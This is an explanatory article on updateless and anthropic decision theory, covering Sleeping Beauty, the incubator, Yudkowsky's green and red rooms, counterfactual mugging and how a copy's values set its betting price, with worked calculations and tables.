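# Updateless decision theory and anthropic decision theory on Sleeping Beauty and problems of copies

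## Sleeping Beauty, copies and why a probability does not settle the choice

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and anthropic decision theory (ADT) are two accounts of how an agent should choose when it does not know which of several copies of itself it is, or which of several indistinguishable moments it is living through. Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. Stuart Armstrong proposed ADT in 2011 and revised it in 2017. In standard decision theory, an agent settles the probabilities and then picks the act with the best expected result. Dai and Armstrong instead ask which rule of action is best from the start, without assigning a probability to being any particular copy.

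Updateless decision theory and anthropic decision theory both respond to indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about who, where or when one is. It can remain even when one knows all the facts about the world. It is usually harmless. For example, someone unsure whether it is 1:01 or 1:02 need not change her mind about anything else. It becomes a problem when the number of places or times at which she might find herself depends on the fact she is trying to guess.

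In the standard example, Sleeping Beauty, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but she cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? Elga (2000) put the question to philosophers in this form in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. The name comes from Robert Stalnaker, who had learnt of such cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff.

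In 2002, Nick Bostrom described the incubator, a similar problem without sleep or drugs. A machine tosses a coin and creates one person on heads, or two people in separate, identical rooms on tails. (Bostrom's own version swaps heads and tails.) Like Beauty, someone who finds herself in one of the rooms must ask how probable it is that the coin landed heads. Unlike Beauty, she did not exist before the toss, so she has no earlier self who could have made plans for her.

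### One half or one third

Halfers, including the philosopher David Lewis, argue that Beauty should still assign heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake however the coin landed, so waking rules out neither outcome, and she should keep the probability she started with.

Bostrom's self-sampling assumption (SSA) turns this idea into a general rule. You keep the ordinary probability of each possible world, then treat yourself as a random member of a set of observers within it, called the reference class. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, takes this class to be all the Beauties who wake in the experiment. Heads then keeps its probability of 1/2, all of it on Monday, while the 1/2 for tails splits evenly between Monday and Tuesday.

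Thirders argue that the probability of heads is 1/3 because, if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads. This matches a general rule, the self-indication assumption (SIA), also named by Bostrom, under which you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers you might be. Beauty's three possible situations get equal probability because each belongs to a world of probability 1/2. SIA favours worlds with more observers, without limit. If the incubator made a thousand people on tails, the probability of heads would fall to 1/1001.

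| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, and it is Tuesday | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Monday in total | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, once she learns it is Monday | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Elga's argument for 1/3 uses the last row. Given tails, Monday and Tuesday are subjectively the same, so they deserve equal probability. Elga holds that Beauty's beliefs on waking should be the same if the researchers wake her on Monday first and toss the coin only that evening, to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. In that case, if she learns that it is Monday, the fair coin has yet to be tossed, so she should give heads 1/2. Heads-and-Monday is therefore as likely as tails-and-Monday, so all three situations are equally likely and heads gets 1/3. Elga grants the halfers' premise that Beauty learns nothing on waking that rules out a possible world, but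 he argues that her probability for heads changes because the date has become relevant to the coin.

The dispute continues. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) calls 1/3 the dominant position and argues for 1/2. One of Zhang's objections, taken from Marc Burock, is that moving the toss to Monday evening changes what Beauty knows, because if she is told that it is Monday, she can then infer that the coin has not been tossed. She could not infer this in the original problem. Zhang then keeps the toss on Sunday and gets 2/3 for heads given Monday. This shows that the halfer's numbers are consistent, but the calculation assumes that heads-and-Monday has probability 1/2, which is the point in dispute. Against the long-run argument, Zhang offers a game that pays 1 on heads and 2 on tails. A third of the winnings come from heads, but the probability of heads is still 1/2.

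SSA also has a weakness, because its answer depends on the reference class. Suppose the incubator's world also contains bystanders who know they are not in the experiment, and the reference class includes them. A person in one of the rooms should then reason that she was more likely to be there on tails, when the rooms hold a larger share of the class. With one bystander the probability of heads drops to 3/7, with ten it is about 0.35, and as the number grows it approaches the thirder's 1/3. It is hard to see why bystanders should affect the probability of heads. SIA avoids this problem, provided the class includes every situation the observer might be in.

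Some philosophers suspect that the Sleeping Beauty problem contains two different questions. Zhang reports an example from Berry Groisman, in which someone repeatedly tosses a coin, adding one green ball to a box on heads and two red balls on tails. The chance of adding a green ball on any toss is 1/2, but after many tosses the chance of drawing a green ball from the box is 1/3. Armstrong makes a similar point about frequencies. Beauty can count the experiments in which she was right or the wakings at which she was right, and the two counts give different answers. One might hope that a decision with money at stake would show which count matters.

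### Four prices for one coupon

Armstrong supplies the decision. At every waking someone offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and she has to name the highest price at which she would buy. Assume that each extra pound is worth as much to her as the last, and that she values money won at either waking equally. (The price also depends on how copies value each other, and that assumption fixes it.)

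Her probability for tails is not enough to set a price. If the coin landed tails, she gets the same offer on both days in exactly the same state of mind, so whatever she does today she also does on the other day. The price also depends on whether she may count the other purchase when she weighs this one.

On causal decision theory (CDT) she should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Buying on one day does not cause her to buy on the other, so she counts one coupon. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has her choose the act that is best in expectation given that she chooses it, counting what it implies about her copies. If she buys now, that is as good as proof that on tails she buys twice, and she counts both coupons. Writing *x* for the price:

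| Decision theory and belief | Expected gain from buying | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x* | £1/2 |
| CDT with SIA | ⅔(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = ⅔ − *x* | £2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | ½ · 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = 1 − (3/2)*x* | £2/3 |
| EDT with SIA | ⅔ · 2(1 − *x*) − ⅓*x* = 4/3 − (5/3)*x* | £4/5 |

A seller who sees Beauty pay up to 67p cannot tell whether she is a thirder who follows CDT or a halfer who follows EDT. The seller also could not predict her price from her belief alone, since a halfer may pay at most 50p or 67p, and a thirder at most 67p or 80p.

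The middle rows match because the thirder multiplies the probability of a world by the number of wakings in it, the evidential reasoner multiplies the stakes by the same number, and the product is the same. This explanation is from Conitzer (2015), *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, which credits the underlying observation about evidential betting to Frank Arntzenius and a general proof to Rachael Briggs. The proof requires that Beauty have the same information at every waking. The match also undermines the most obvious way to settle the dispute, which is to look for bets that guarantee one side a loss, because a halfer can escape some of those bets by adopting EDT.

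The best of the four prices for her is 67p, the break-even price over the whole experiment. Buying at price *x* gains (1 − *x*) twice on tails and loses *x* once on heads, an average gain of 1 − (3/2)*x*. The causal halfer turns down coupons at 60p that would earn her 10p per experiment on average. The evidential thirder counts the second waking twice, once in her probability and once in the stakes. When offered coupons at 75p, she therefore expects at each waking to gain about 8p by buying, but she loses 12.5p per experiment on average.

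Conitzer proved more generally in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) that a thirder who follows CDT maximises her expected payoff, so long as she knows the bets in advance and her betting affects neither later wakings nor the outcomes of other bets. This supports thirders but is hardly decisive, since the evidential halfer does exactly as well in this experiment. The halfer can add that belief and betting are separate matters. She thinks heads and tails equally likely, but pays more than 50p because she collects twice if the coin lands tails.

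All of this assumes that Beauty wants to maximise her expected money. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead has her maximise the growth rate of her wealth, a rule for sizing bets known as the Kelly criterion. Her betting strategy is then the same whether she judges it before the experiment or on waking.

### The green and red rooms

A case that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2009 makes it harder to respond to the 80p mistake by choosing between SIA and EDT and changing nothing else, because SSA and SIA give the same probability in that case.

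An agent goes to sleep not knowing the 256th binary digit of pi, which serves as the coin. If the digit is 1 (heads), an experimenter makes twenty copies of the agent and puts eighteen in green rooms and two in red ones. If it is 0 (tails), two copies go into green rooms and eighteen into red. The agent wakes in a green room. Before looking around, the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities held before any observation, gives heads 1/2. Updating, or changing those probabilities in the light of what one observes, gives

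P(heads | green) = (½ × 18/20) / (½ × 18/20 + ½ × 2/20) = 0.9.

Twenty people exist either way, so SIA gives neither possibility extra weight for having more people. SSA also gives 90% if the reference class includes all twenty. Only a halfer who restricted the reference class to the people in green rooms would stay at 1/2.

Now the experimenter asks everyone in a green room the same question: shall I pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one? The deal goes through if they all say yes. The copies care about one another equally, and a dollar stands for one unit of whatever they value. (Yudkowsky suggested a $50 fine for conflicting answers, to help causal reasoners coordinate.) On heads the copies together gain 18 × 1 − 2 × 3 = $12. On tails they gain 2 × 1 − 18 × 3 = −$52. With the updated probability, "yes" looks good:

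0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60.

Before the experiment, the same agent can work out what it is worth to have every green-room copy say yes:

0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20.

So the agent goes to sleep hoping that the copies will refuse, but each copy in a green room applies Bayes' rule correctly and accepts. The same conflict arises for an agent that doesn't care about other people. Yudkowsky also gave a version for an agent that wants only paperclips, where "yes" creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of "yes" is +0.6 paperclips after the update and −1 before it. He concluded that an agent able to modify itself would stop its future copies from updating in this way. It could, for instance, choose a policy beforehand, which is a rule that specifies what to do for every observation. UDT starts from this possibility.

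A commenter called Psy-Kosh replied that the case did not depend on copying. In Psy-Kosh's version, twenty ordinary people agree on a plan, and then each draws a marble, without looking or putting it back, from a bucket that holds either eighteen green marbles and two red or the reverse. Everyone who draws green answers the experimenter's question, for the same payoffs as before. Each of them should be 90% sure that the bucket is mostly green, whatever theory of personal identity they hold, yet a group that agrees to say yes loses $20 on average. Yudkowsky accepted this version. If the case counts against updating, it therefore counts against updating on the draw of a marble as much as on one's own existence, which is a much broader conclusion than he had set out to show.

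The other possible source of the error is the way each person uses the 90%. The $5.60 equals (18 × 12 − 2 × 52)/20, which counts the $12 eighteen times, once for each person who might be deciding, although the group receives it only once. If each person faced a separate bet with its own payout to the group, saying yes would also be right beforehand, with an expected gain of ½ × 18 × 12 − ½ × 2 × 52 = $56. But they make one joint decision, and each person treats the whole result as her own doing.

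Bostrom suggested a repair along these lines, in a conversation that Yudkowsky reported. Each decider should take only a share of the responsibility: an eighteenth of the result on heads, where eighteen people decide, and half of it on tails, where two do. The sum becomes

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = 0.60 − 2.60 = −$2,

and the agent refuses, as it had wanted to from the start. The repair does not depend on the particular payoffs. Dividing by the number of deciders cancels the factor that updating introduced, and what remains is the earlier −$20 divided by ten. It also works on the coupon, where an evidential thirder who takes half the responsibility for a double purchase pays at most 67p.

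Yudkowsky's first reaction to the proposal was "Ewwww". An agent who wants the group to do well has no obvious reason to care about her share of the credit. The division also gives some agents the wrong answer. An evidential halfer who adopts it stops buying coupons when the price reaches 50p, although the most she would pay without it was already the best limit. Armstrong therefore lists responsibility for a joint decision, along with the probability and the decision theory, among the things that affect what Beauty does.

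## Updateless decision theory: choosing a rule before knowing which copy you are

Dai's theory avoids the mistake in the green room without dividing responsibility, because his agent never updates its probability to 90%. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes the agent as a computer program with source code S. The agent receives everything it remembers and perceives as one string of symbols, the input X, and must return another string, the output Y. Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X rather than some other output.

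The first consequences are purely mathematical. Any program that runs S on X as one of its steps will receive Y, and so will any program that instead runs code that always gives the same answers as S. Dai treats the physical world as a program of this kind. If the world contains two copies of the agent with the same experiences, it runs S on X in two places and gets the same output in both. Beauty's two purchases are likewise the output of one computation, so she may count the other purchase when she sets her price for the coupon, even though she does not cause it and need not treat today's choice as evidence about it.

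The agent is unsure which program its world is, so it carries a list of candidates, together with a utility function over the ways they might all run (their "execution histories"). If what it wants from one program does not depend on what happens in another, this comes down to a probability for each program and a utility for each history. The agent then decides as follows:

1. It receives X and looks for the places where the programs run S on X, or run something logically tied to that.
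2. For each output Y, it estimates how probable the various histories would be if it returned Y.
3. It weights the utilities by those probabilities, adds them up over every program on the list, and returns the Y with the highest total.

The estimates in step 2 come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition" subroutine. The subroutine was a placeholder, because nobody knew how an agent should form beliefs about mathematics it has not worked out.

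Dai's agent does not update its probabilities when it sees X. A Bayesian would set the probability of every world that conflicts with X to zero, then scale up the rest until they summed to one. If a program never runs S on X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return there, it adds the same amount to the total for every Y, so the agent can ignore it. Scaling up the probabilities of the other programs would not change which Y has the highest total.

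So in ordinary situations the agent behaves as if it had updated. In Dai's example, the agent predicts each draw from an urn of five red and five white balls, and its score rewards accurate probabilities. It scores best by giving red a probability of 1/2 on the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the probabilities Bayes' rule gives. The two methods lead to different choices only when what happens in a world that X rules out still depends on what S returns for X.

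### Paying for a coin that has already landed

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov devised in 2009, is the standard example of this. Omega, a being that predicts people's choices very reliably, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega is asking for the money.

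An agent that updates knows that the $10,000 is out of reach, so it keeps its $100. Dai's agent finds that its output for "heads" matters in both worlds, because Omega's prediction on tails depends on it too. If it starts with $100, its expected balance is

pay: ½ · 0 + ½ · 10,100 = $5,050

refuse: ½ · 100 + ½ · 100 = $100

and it pays. Omega need not be anywhere near perfect. With these payoffs, paying is the better policy so long as the predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

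Many people find it absurd to hand over $100 for a prize they have certainly missed, and Omega makes the story no easier to believe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an equivalent problem that needs only a shrewd opponent. Alice draws a card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob is good at reasoning about Alice, so if she is someone who shows low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is high. She then loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents either way. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card, losing 25 cents she could have saved by showing it, so that Bob can't infer when her card is high.

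### The correction of 2010

In the 2009 version of the theory, the agent chooses an output only for the input it has received. In February 2010, Dai published a case in which this method fails. One copy of the agent receives the number 1, another receives the number 2, and each must choose A or B. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

Copy 1 needs to know what would follow from returning A. That depends on what S returns for input 2, which the algorithm gives it no way to determine. Copy 2 has the same problem with input 1. If they resolve it in the same way, they both choose the same option, such as A, and get nothing. Dai had assumed that the best overall plan would result if each copy chose its own best output, because their reasoning is so closely correlated. Here the correlation hurts them by making them more likely to choose the same option.

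His correction, known as UDT1.1, has the agent choose a whole policy. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formal version. Let *f* be a mapping from inputs to outputs, and let *E* be a full set of histories, one for each program. *U*(*E*) is the utility of those histories, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that they would occur if the agent implemented *f*. The agent computes

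EU(*f*) = Σ*ᴇ* *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

for every mapping, and picks the *f* with the highest value. Only then does it look at its input X and return *f*(X).

With two inputs and two outputs, there are four possible mappings. The two that assign both copies the same letter are worth nothing, and the other two are worth $20 each. The copies do the same calculation before either reads its number, so if they break the tie in the same way, they choose the same mapping, perhaps "A for 1, B for 2", and output different letters.

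McAllister doubted that the correction was needed. A designer can give the 2009 agent a mathematical intuition that assigns probability 1 to the other copy returning B when the agent's input is 1, and probability 1 to the other copy returning A when the input is 2. Both copies then choose correctly. A critic called this cheating, and that seems right. Such an agent could exist, but it succeeds because its designer has already picked the strategies.

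### Sleeping Beauty without a probability for Monday

Beauty's coupon pays £1 on tails and costs *x*. Written in Dai's style, her world is a short program:

```
def P(coin):
    money = 0
    if coin == "heads":
        if S("awake") == "buy": money -= x       # Monday
    if coin == "tails":
        if S("awake") == "buy": money += 1 - x   # Monday
        if S("awake") == "buy": money += 1 - x   # Tuesday
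    return money
```

If S returns "refuse", she gains nothing, whether the coin lands heads or tails. If it returns "buy", her expected gain is again 1 − (3/2)*x*, which is positive for any price below £2/3. This calculation uses only Sunday's probabilities of heads and tails, and no probability that today is Monday. Monday and Tuesday are two lines of the program that run S on the same input. She therefore arrives at a price limit of about 67p without having to decide whether the probability of heads when she wakes is one half or one third.

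Suppose the researchers tell her the day. Her input is now "Monday" or "Tuesday", and she can set a different price for each. The program runs S on "Monday" once whichever way the coin lands, so a Monday purchase is worth ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, and she pays up to 50p. It runs S on "Tuesday" only on tails, so the heads world adds nothing to either option, and she pays up to £1. A thirder who followed CDT would have the same three prices, so someone who watched Beauty bet would think she was a thirder, though she never uses the probability 1/3.

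The coupon is an easy case because the two purchases add up, so an agent can weight each waking by a probability and find the right price. Dai gave a harder case in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, another 2009 post. Someone copies you in your sleep, and you both wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A, button B gives you vaccine B, and button C gives you A if you are the original and B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to have a vaccine that works, but you don't know which vaccine does. So you both press C, and each of you gets a different vaccine.

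You can't assign a value to what happens at each location separately, because getting vaccine A is useful if the other person gets B and redundant if the other person gets A. If you consider what happens to both of you, each button has the same result whichever person you are, so the probability of being the original doesn't affect the choice. Dai wrote that unless somebody extends decision theory to give such a probability a use, it isn't clear what people are arguing about when they argue over Sleeping Beauty.

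cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, paraphrased Dai's idea more bluntly: Beauty can act as if there were no fact of the matter about whether it is Monday or Tuesday. "You're all your copies at once", until you learn something that tells them apart. For an agent of Dai's kind, the question "which of the places that run S on X am I in?" has no answer that could change the choice, because the choice takes effect in all of them. As an account of choosing, this follows directly from the algorithm. As an account of the world it would be too strong, since a Beauty who looks at a newspaper will find one date on it, and she can sensibly wonder beforehand which it will be.

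### From probabilities to values

Tails counts double in Beauty's program because she cares about her total winnings, and tails adds the results of two purchases to that total. If she cared about her average winnings per waking, she would pay at most 50p. Dai's *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* makes the general point that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". When a world contains more copies of you, Dai's agent asks how much more events there matter, while others ask how much more probable the copies make that world.

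Dai saw three ways to respond. Someone with firm views about probability and weak ones about ethics can adjust the ethics to fit, and someone in the opposite position can adjust the probabilities. A third option is to deny that the two subjects should be linked in this way. He reported going back and forth between the first two.

A commenter on that post objected that UDT repairs some errors in older theories and then "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Dai answered that the link is informative, because someone with strong reasons for or against SIA thereby learns something about her own preferences. In a later exchange, a critic objected more sharply that UDT, which Dai had invented to understand anthropic reasoning, "mostly pushes the problem under the rug". If you go through many experiments in which someone copies you, you will remember afterwards how often you turned out to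 be the original. That looks like a plain matter of fact, so there ought to be a right answer about what to expect, whatever you value.

Dai replied with a thought experiment about cake. Each round starts with one subject, A. An experimenter makes two copies, B and C, and asks all three to guess "A" or "Not-A" before they see their labels. The experimenter then reveals the labels, makes one duplicate of each person, and gives cake to the duplicate of anyone who guessed correctly. The duplicates eat the cake so that A doesn't get sick of it. At the end of the round, the experimenter deletes everyone except A, who goes on to the next round.

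The three are in the same state of mind, so they all make the same guess. If they guess "A", one of them is right and the round produces one cake, while if they guess "not-A", two are right and it produces two. Over a hundred rounds, guessing "A" produces 100 cakes and guessing "not-A" produces 200. Yet the person left at the end remembers the label turning out to be A in all hundred rounds. A subject who trusted that record would always guess "A", which produces half as many cakes.

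The critic replied that killing observers to change the frequency is cheating. If you count everyone who was ever told a label, a third of them were told "A", so "Not-A" is the better guess. This is a fair reply. The example shows that the frequency a survivor remembers can be a bad guide to action, but other ways of counting avoid this problem.

It also partly supports Dai's ethical claim, in a way he did not spell out. Two cakes are better than one only if the pleasure of every duplicate counts equally. The duplicates who eat the cake do not outlast the round, so an agent who cared only about the line that continues would have no reason to prefer either guess. An agent who cared only about A's duplicates would guess "A". These agents can agree about who gets which label and still guess differently. None of this explains what a subject should expect to see, which is what the critic had asked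 for.

Dai himself later gave the complaint more weight. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that treating the rival approaches to anthropic reasoning as different preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", and he asked whether this treatment is right and where the preferences come from. He also pointed out that the utility function in UDT ranks whole histories of the world, so it cannot represent caring about oneself more than about an exact copy, which people do seem to do.

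### An earlier self that cannot foresee everything

*Embedded Agency* first appeared online in 2018, and Demski expanded it in 2020. It surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and so is smaller than that world. Its remarks on anthropics are brief. Demski and Garrabrant list "reasoning with how many copies of yourself exist" among the open problems, and mention anthropic decision theory once, as a difficulty for an agent that has to include itself in its picture of the world.

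If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, should one of them act as if it controlled both? One proposal is to treat an agent as fully controlling its exact copies, with that control falling sharply as similarity decreases. Demski and Garrabrant ask how this would work but offer no answer. Dai's algorithm handles exact copies well, but an agent that meets a near-copy has to rely on its mathematical intuition, the part of the algorithm that Dai left unspecified.

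Their main objection to UDT is that it "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations", though they call it an elegant solution to a fairly broad class of problems. Beauty can foresee them on Sunday because the researchers have told her everything that might happen. But an agent in the real world sometimes has to consider possibilities that had never occurred to it, and its earlier self cannot have chosen a policy for those.

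Even if the earlier self can list every situation, it may be unable to search through all the policies. With two actions, ten possible observations give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, and twenty give more than a million. The 2010 correction introduced this growth, because the agent in the 2009 version compared only two actions for the one observation it had made. The agent can still choose an action for each observation separately when the results of acting on one don't depend on what it would do after another, which is not the case in problems with copies or predictors. Demski and Garrabrant add that the theory gives the larger search to the earlier self, which is usually the less capable one.

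These objections count against UDT as a general theory of how to choose, but they don't affect the answer to Sleeping Beauty, because she has only one observation and two actions.

Another gap in UDT1.1 is that it ignores what it observes when it chooses a policy, but not what it calculates. In the green and red rooms, for example, the coin was a digit of pi, which an agent with enough time could work out. In a 2023 comment on cousin_it's post, Dai explained how this gap can cost an agent money. Two players each write down a sum. If the sums total $10 or less, each player gets what they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A weak player who faces a UDT1.1 agent with enormous computing power can reason that it will simulate her, take her demand as settled, and make the best reply. So she demands $9 and leaves it $1. The obvious remedy is an agent that does not update on its own calculations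 either, but Dai wrote that nobody knows how to build one without creating other problems. Demski and Garrabrant also list the problem as open, under the name "logical updatelessness".

Dai's 2023 list also includes a problem for humans. His agent can inspect its own source code, so the relation between its choice and a copy's is a well-defined mathematical question. People have no such access, and it is unclear how they should reason about these relations. By 2023 Dai was unsure "whether UDT is even on the right track" and had mostly stopped working on decision theory. Demski has continued. *Understanding Trust* (2025) addresses the relation between an agent's earlier and later selves by studying when one moment of an agent can trust another. Its formal framework makes no explicit use of time or causality, so it can also cover two moments that do not belong to a single agent's life, such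 as those of two copies in separate rooms.

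## Anthropic decision theory: how the choice depends on what copies value

Anthropic decision theory is narrower than UDT because it deals only with agents who may be one of several copies, and leaves out predictors and source code. Armstrong concluded from it that Beauty has no single right price for the coupon, because the right price depends on how her copies value each other.

A reader of Armstrong's *The Doomsday argument in anthropic decision theory* (2017) asked why ADT was needed when UDT already existed. Armstrong agreed that ADT was "nothing but a fragment of UDT". He had written it for philosophers who work on anthropic problems, hoping to lead them to UDT from assumptions they would find natural. Seven philosophy journals rejected the paper, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published it as a report. According to Armstrong, the reviewers either thought it unimportant or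 were committed to answering such problems with probabilities.

### Three principles

Armstrong starts from consistency over time. If an earlier self wants the same things as all her later copies, the copies should do what she would have chosen for them. On Sunday, Beauty can foresee the whole experiment, and she would fix her later answers in advance if she could. She should therefore give the answers she would have fixed when she wakes, even though nothing binds her to them.

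For the incubator, where no earlier self could have made a plan, Armstrong adds that outside details are irrelevant. Suppose that when Beauty wakes, you offer to restore her memories from before the experiment, for a fee, while she decides about the coupon. She should not pay, since nothing she could remember would affect which prices are good. Armstrong argues that if remembering an earlier self makes no difference, having had one makes no difference either. The people in the incubator's rooms should act as if the machine had copied somebody who existed before the toss.

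Neither principle covers copies who are selfish towards each other. They may be identical, but each wants the money for herself, so they don't share a goal. For such copies, Armstrong relies on the irrelevance of inside details. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two situations if everyone knows that both have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions, and the same payoffs to each agent from each of those decisions. Linked decisions are ones that cannot vary independently, like Beauty's two purchases on tails.

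### What each kind of Beauty pays

A Beauty who is devoted to an impersonal cause, such as saving the rainforests, gives all her winnings to it. The cause benefits from both purchases on tails, so she pays up to £2/3, the break-even price over the whole experiment. A total utilitarian adds up everyone's welfare, and she pays the same price for a different reason: on tails two people are each better off by 1 − *x*. She need not love all mankind. It is enough that she cares equally about her own copies, even if she would begrudge Cinderella a chocolate bar. (An agent who cared about literally everyone would also have to count the seller's losses, so Armstrong has a machine without consciousness sell the coupons.)

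An average utilitarian who cares only about her copies treats the two tails wakings as two people who each gain 1 − *x*. Their average gain is also 1 − *x*, so the second purchase doesn't raise the average. Her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* = ½ − *x*, so she will pay up to £1/2.

Consistency over time is enough to derive all three prices in the standard experiment. The same prices hold in the incubator once we ignore outside details.

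Selfish Beauties are harder to analyse because "oneself" has to be defined first. Armstrong names the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, but they are otherwise identical. On heads only one of them exists, with equal probability for each, and on tails both exist. A physically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about one particular body, so she gains and loses nothing in a heads world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Sleeping Beauty cares about whoever has her mind. On heads that is the one person who exists, whichever body that person has, while on tails it is still only herself and not the other copy. The payoffs below are Sleeping Beauty's if everyone who gets the offer buys.

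| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected gain | | 1 − (3/2)*x* | ½ − *x* | ½ − (3/4)*x* | ½ − *x* |
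| Highest price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

The two selfish columns differ in one cell. The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same payoffs as the average utilitarian, so by the third principle she pays the same price. The physically selfish Beauty's expected gain is half the total utilitarian's at every price. Halving a utility scale changes no decisions, so Armstrong applies the principle here too and concludes that she pays the total utilitarian's price. This is a loose use of the principle, because the payoffs match only after averaging the two heads worlds.

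A physically selfish agent can reach her price more directly by ignoring the world in which she doesn't exist and rescaling the probabilities of the other two to sum to 1. Heads then has probability 1/3 and tails 2/3, as under SIA, so a single coupon is worth £2/3.

### Trouble with selfishness

Armstrong at first treated selfishness as a single case. *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011) gave selfish Beauties the same price as average utilitarians. Two readers, Beluga and lackofcheese, later argued for £2/3 because a selfish person is indifferent to worlds where she doesn't exist. Armstrong thought both arguments were sound and concluded that the question of what a selfish agent should pay is badly posed. Ordinary selfishness is defined for someone with one future, and there is more than one way to extend it to worlds with copies. The choice of extension matters even for a teleporter that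 scans you, builds a copy far away and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish traveller would use it willingly, but a physically selfish one might refuse.

He also came to think selfishness unstable, in the sense that agents who could change their definition of it would have reason to do so. An example from the incubator makes this clearer. A psychologically selfish Beauty considers what to do if she hears that she is in room 1 and someone offers her a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Room 1 is occupied however the coin lands. Before she hears anything, she reckons that on tails the buyer has only an even chance of being her, so the loss counts half:

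½(1 − *x*) − ½ · *x*/2 = ½ − (3/4)*x*.

She plans to pay up to 67p. Once she knows she is in room 1, any loss on tails is all hers, so her expected gain becomes ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* and she will pay only up to 50p. Her probability for the coin is still 1/2, but learning her room changed whom she cares about, and her earlier self would have wanted to prevent that. Armstrong reasonably attributes this to selfishness rather than to his theory. But most people are selfish to some degree, and ADT gives them no settled answer until they say what they would want in situations they have never been in.

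A causal decision theorist has a different objection, that the third principle seems to assume EDT because it compares situations by their linked decisions. Armstrong replies that even a causal agent would want others, including its own future copies, to follow the principle, so selfish agents can regard it as a deal that benefits them all. A causal agent can accept that and still ask why it should keep the deal once it wakes, when its purchase doesn't affect anyone else's. In the incubator case, the agents also never had a chance to make the deal.

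The objection matters less for the selfish prices. A selfish Beauty gets nothing from the other copy's coupon, so a causal agent with the payoffs and probabilities in the table would name the same two prices. The link between purchases matters for the total utilitarian and the agent with a cause, both of whom would pay at most 50p if they counted only one coupon. For them, Armstrong relies on what Beauty would have wanted on Sunday.

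### Strangers who change the price

The average utilitarian's 50p depends on her caring about nobody outside the experiment. Suppose she also cares about *n* other people, whom the coupon does not affect. On tails the gain of 2(1 − *x*) is shared among *n* + 2 people, and on heads the loss of *x* among *n* + 1. She breaks even when

2(1 − *x*)/(*n* + 2) = *x*/(*n* + 1), so *x* = 2(1 + *n*)/(3*n* + 4).

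This price is 1/2 with no outsiders and about 0.64 with eight. With a very large number of outsiders, it is close to the total utilitarian's price of 2/3.

SSA has the same problem with its reference class. Adding one bystander to the class lowered the probability of heads to 3/7, which makes the probability of tails 4/7, and an average utilitarian who cares about one outsider will pay up to £4/7. The two formulas agree for every *n*. The dependence is easier to accept in a price than in a probability, because what you will pay naturally depends on whom you care about. That offers little reassurance to someone who doubts average utilitarianism because of this dependence.

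### Agents who are not identical

So far every Beauty has been an exact copy of every other. To go beyond this case, Armstrong defines a linking between two agents as any restriction on the pairs of decisions they could reach. A linking is self-confirming if, when both agents believe it, their decisions fit it. If two identical agents both believe "we will decide the same way", they reason alike from that belief and do decide the same way, so the linking is self-confirming. If they both believe "we will decide in opposite ways", they still reason alike and decide the same way, so that linking is not self-confirming.

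An ADT agent looks for self-confirming linkings and accepts them with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given the linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. In the simplest case, the agents are exact copies, and the theory gives the prices above.

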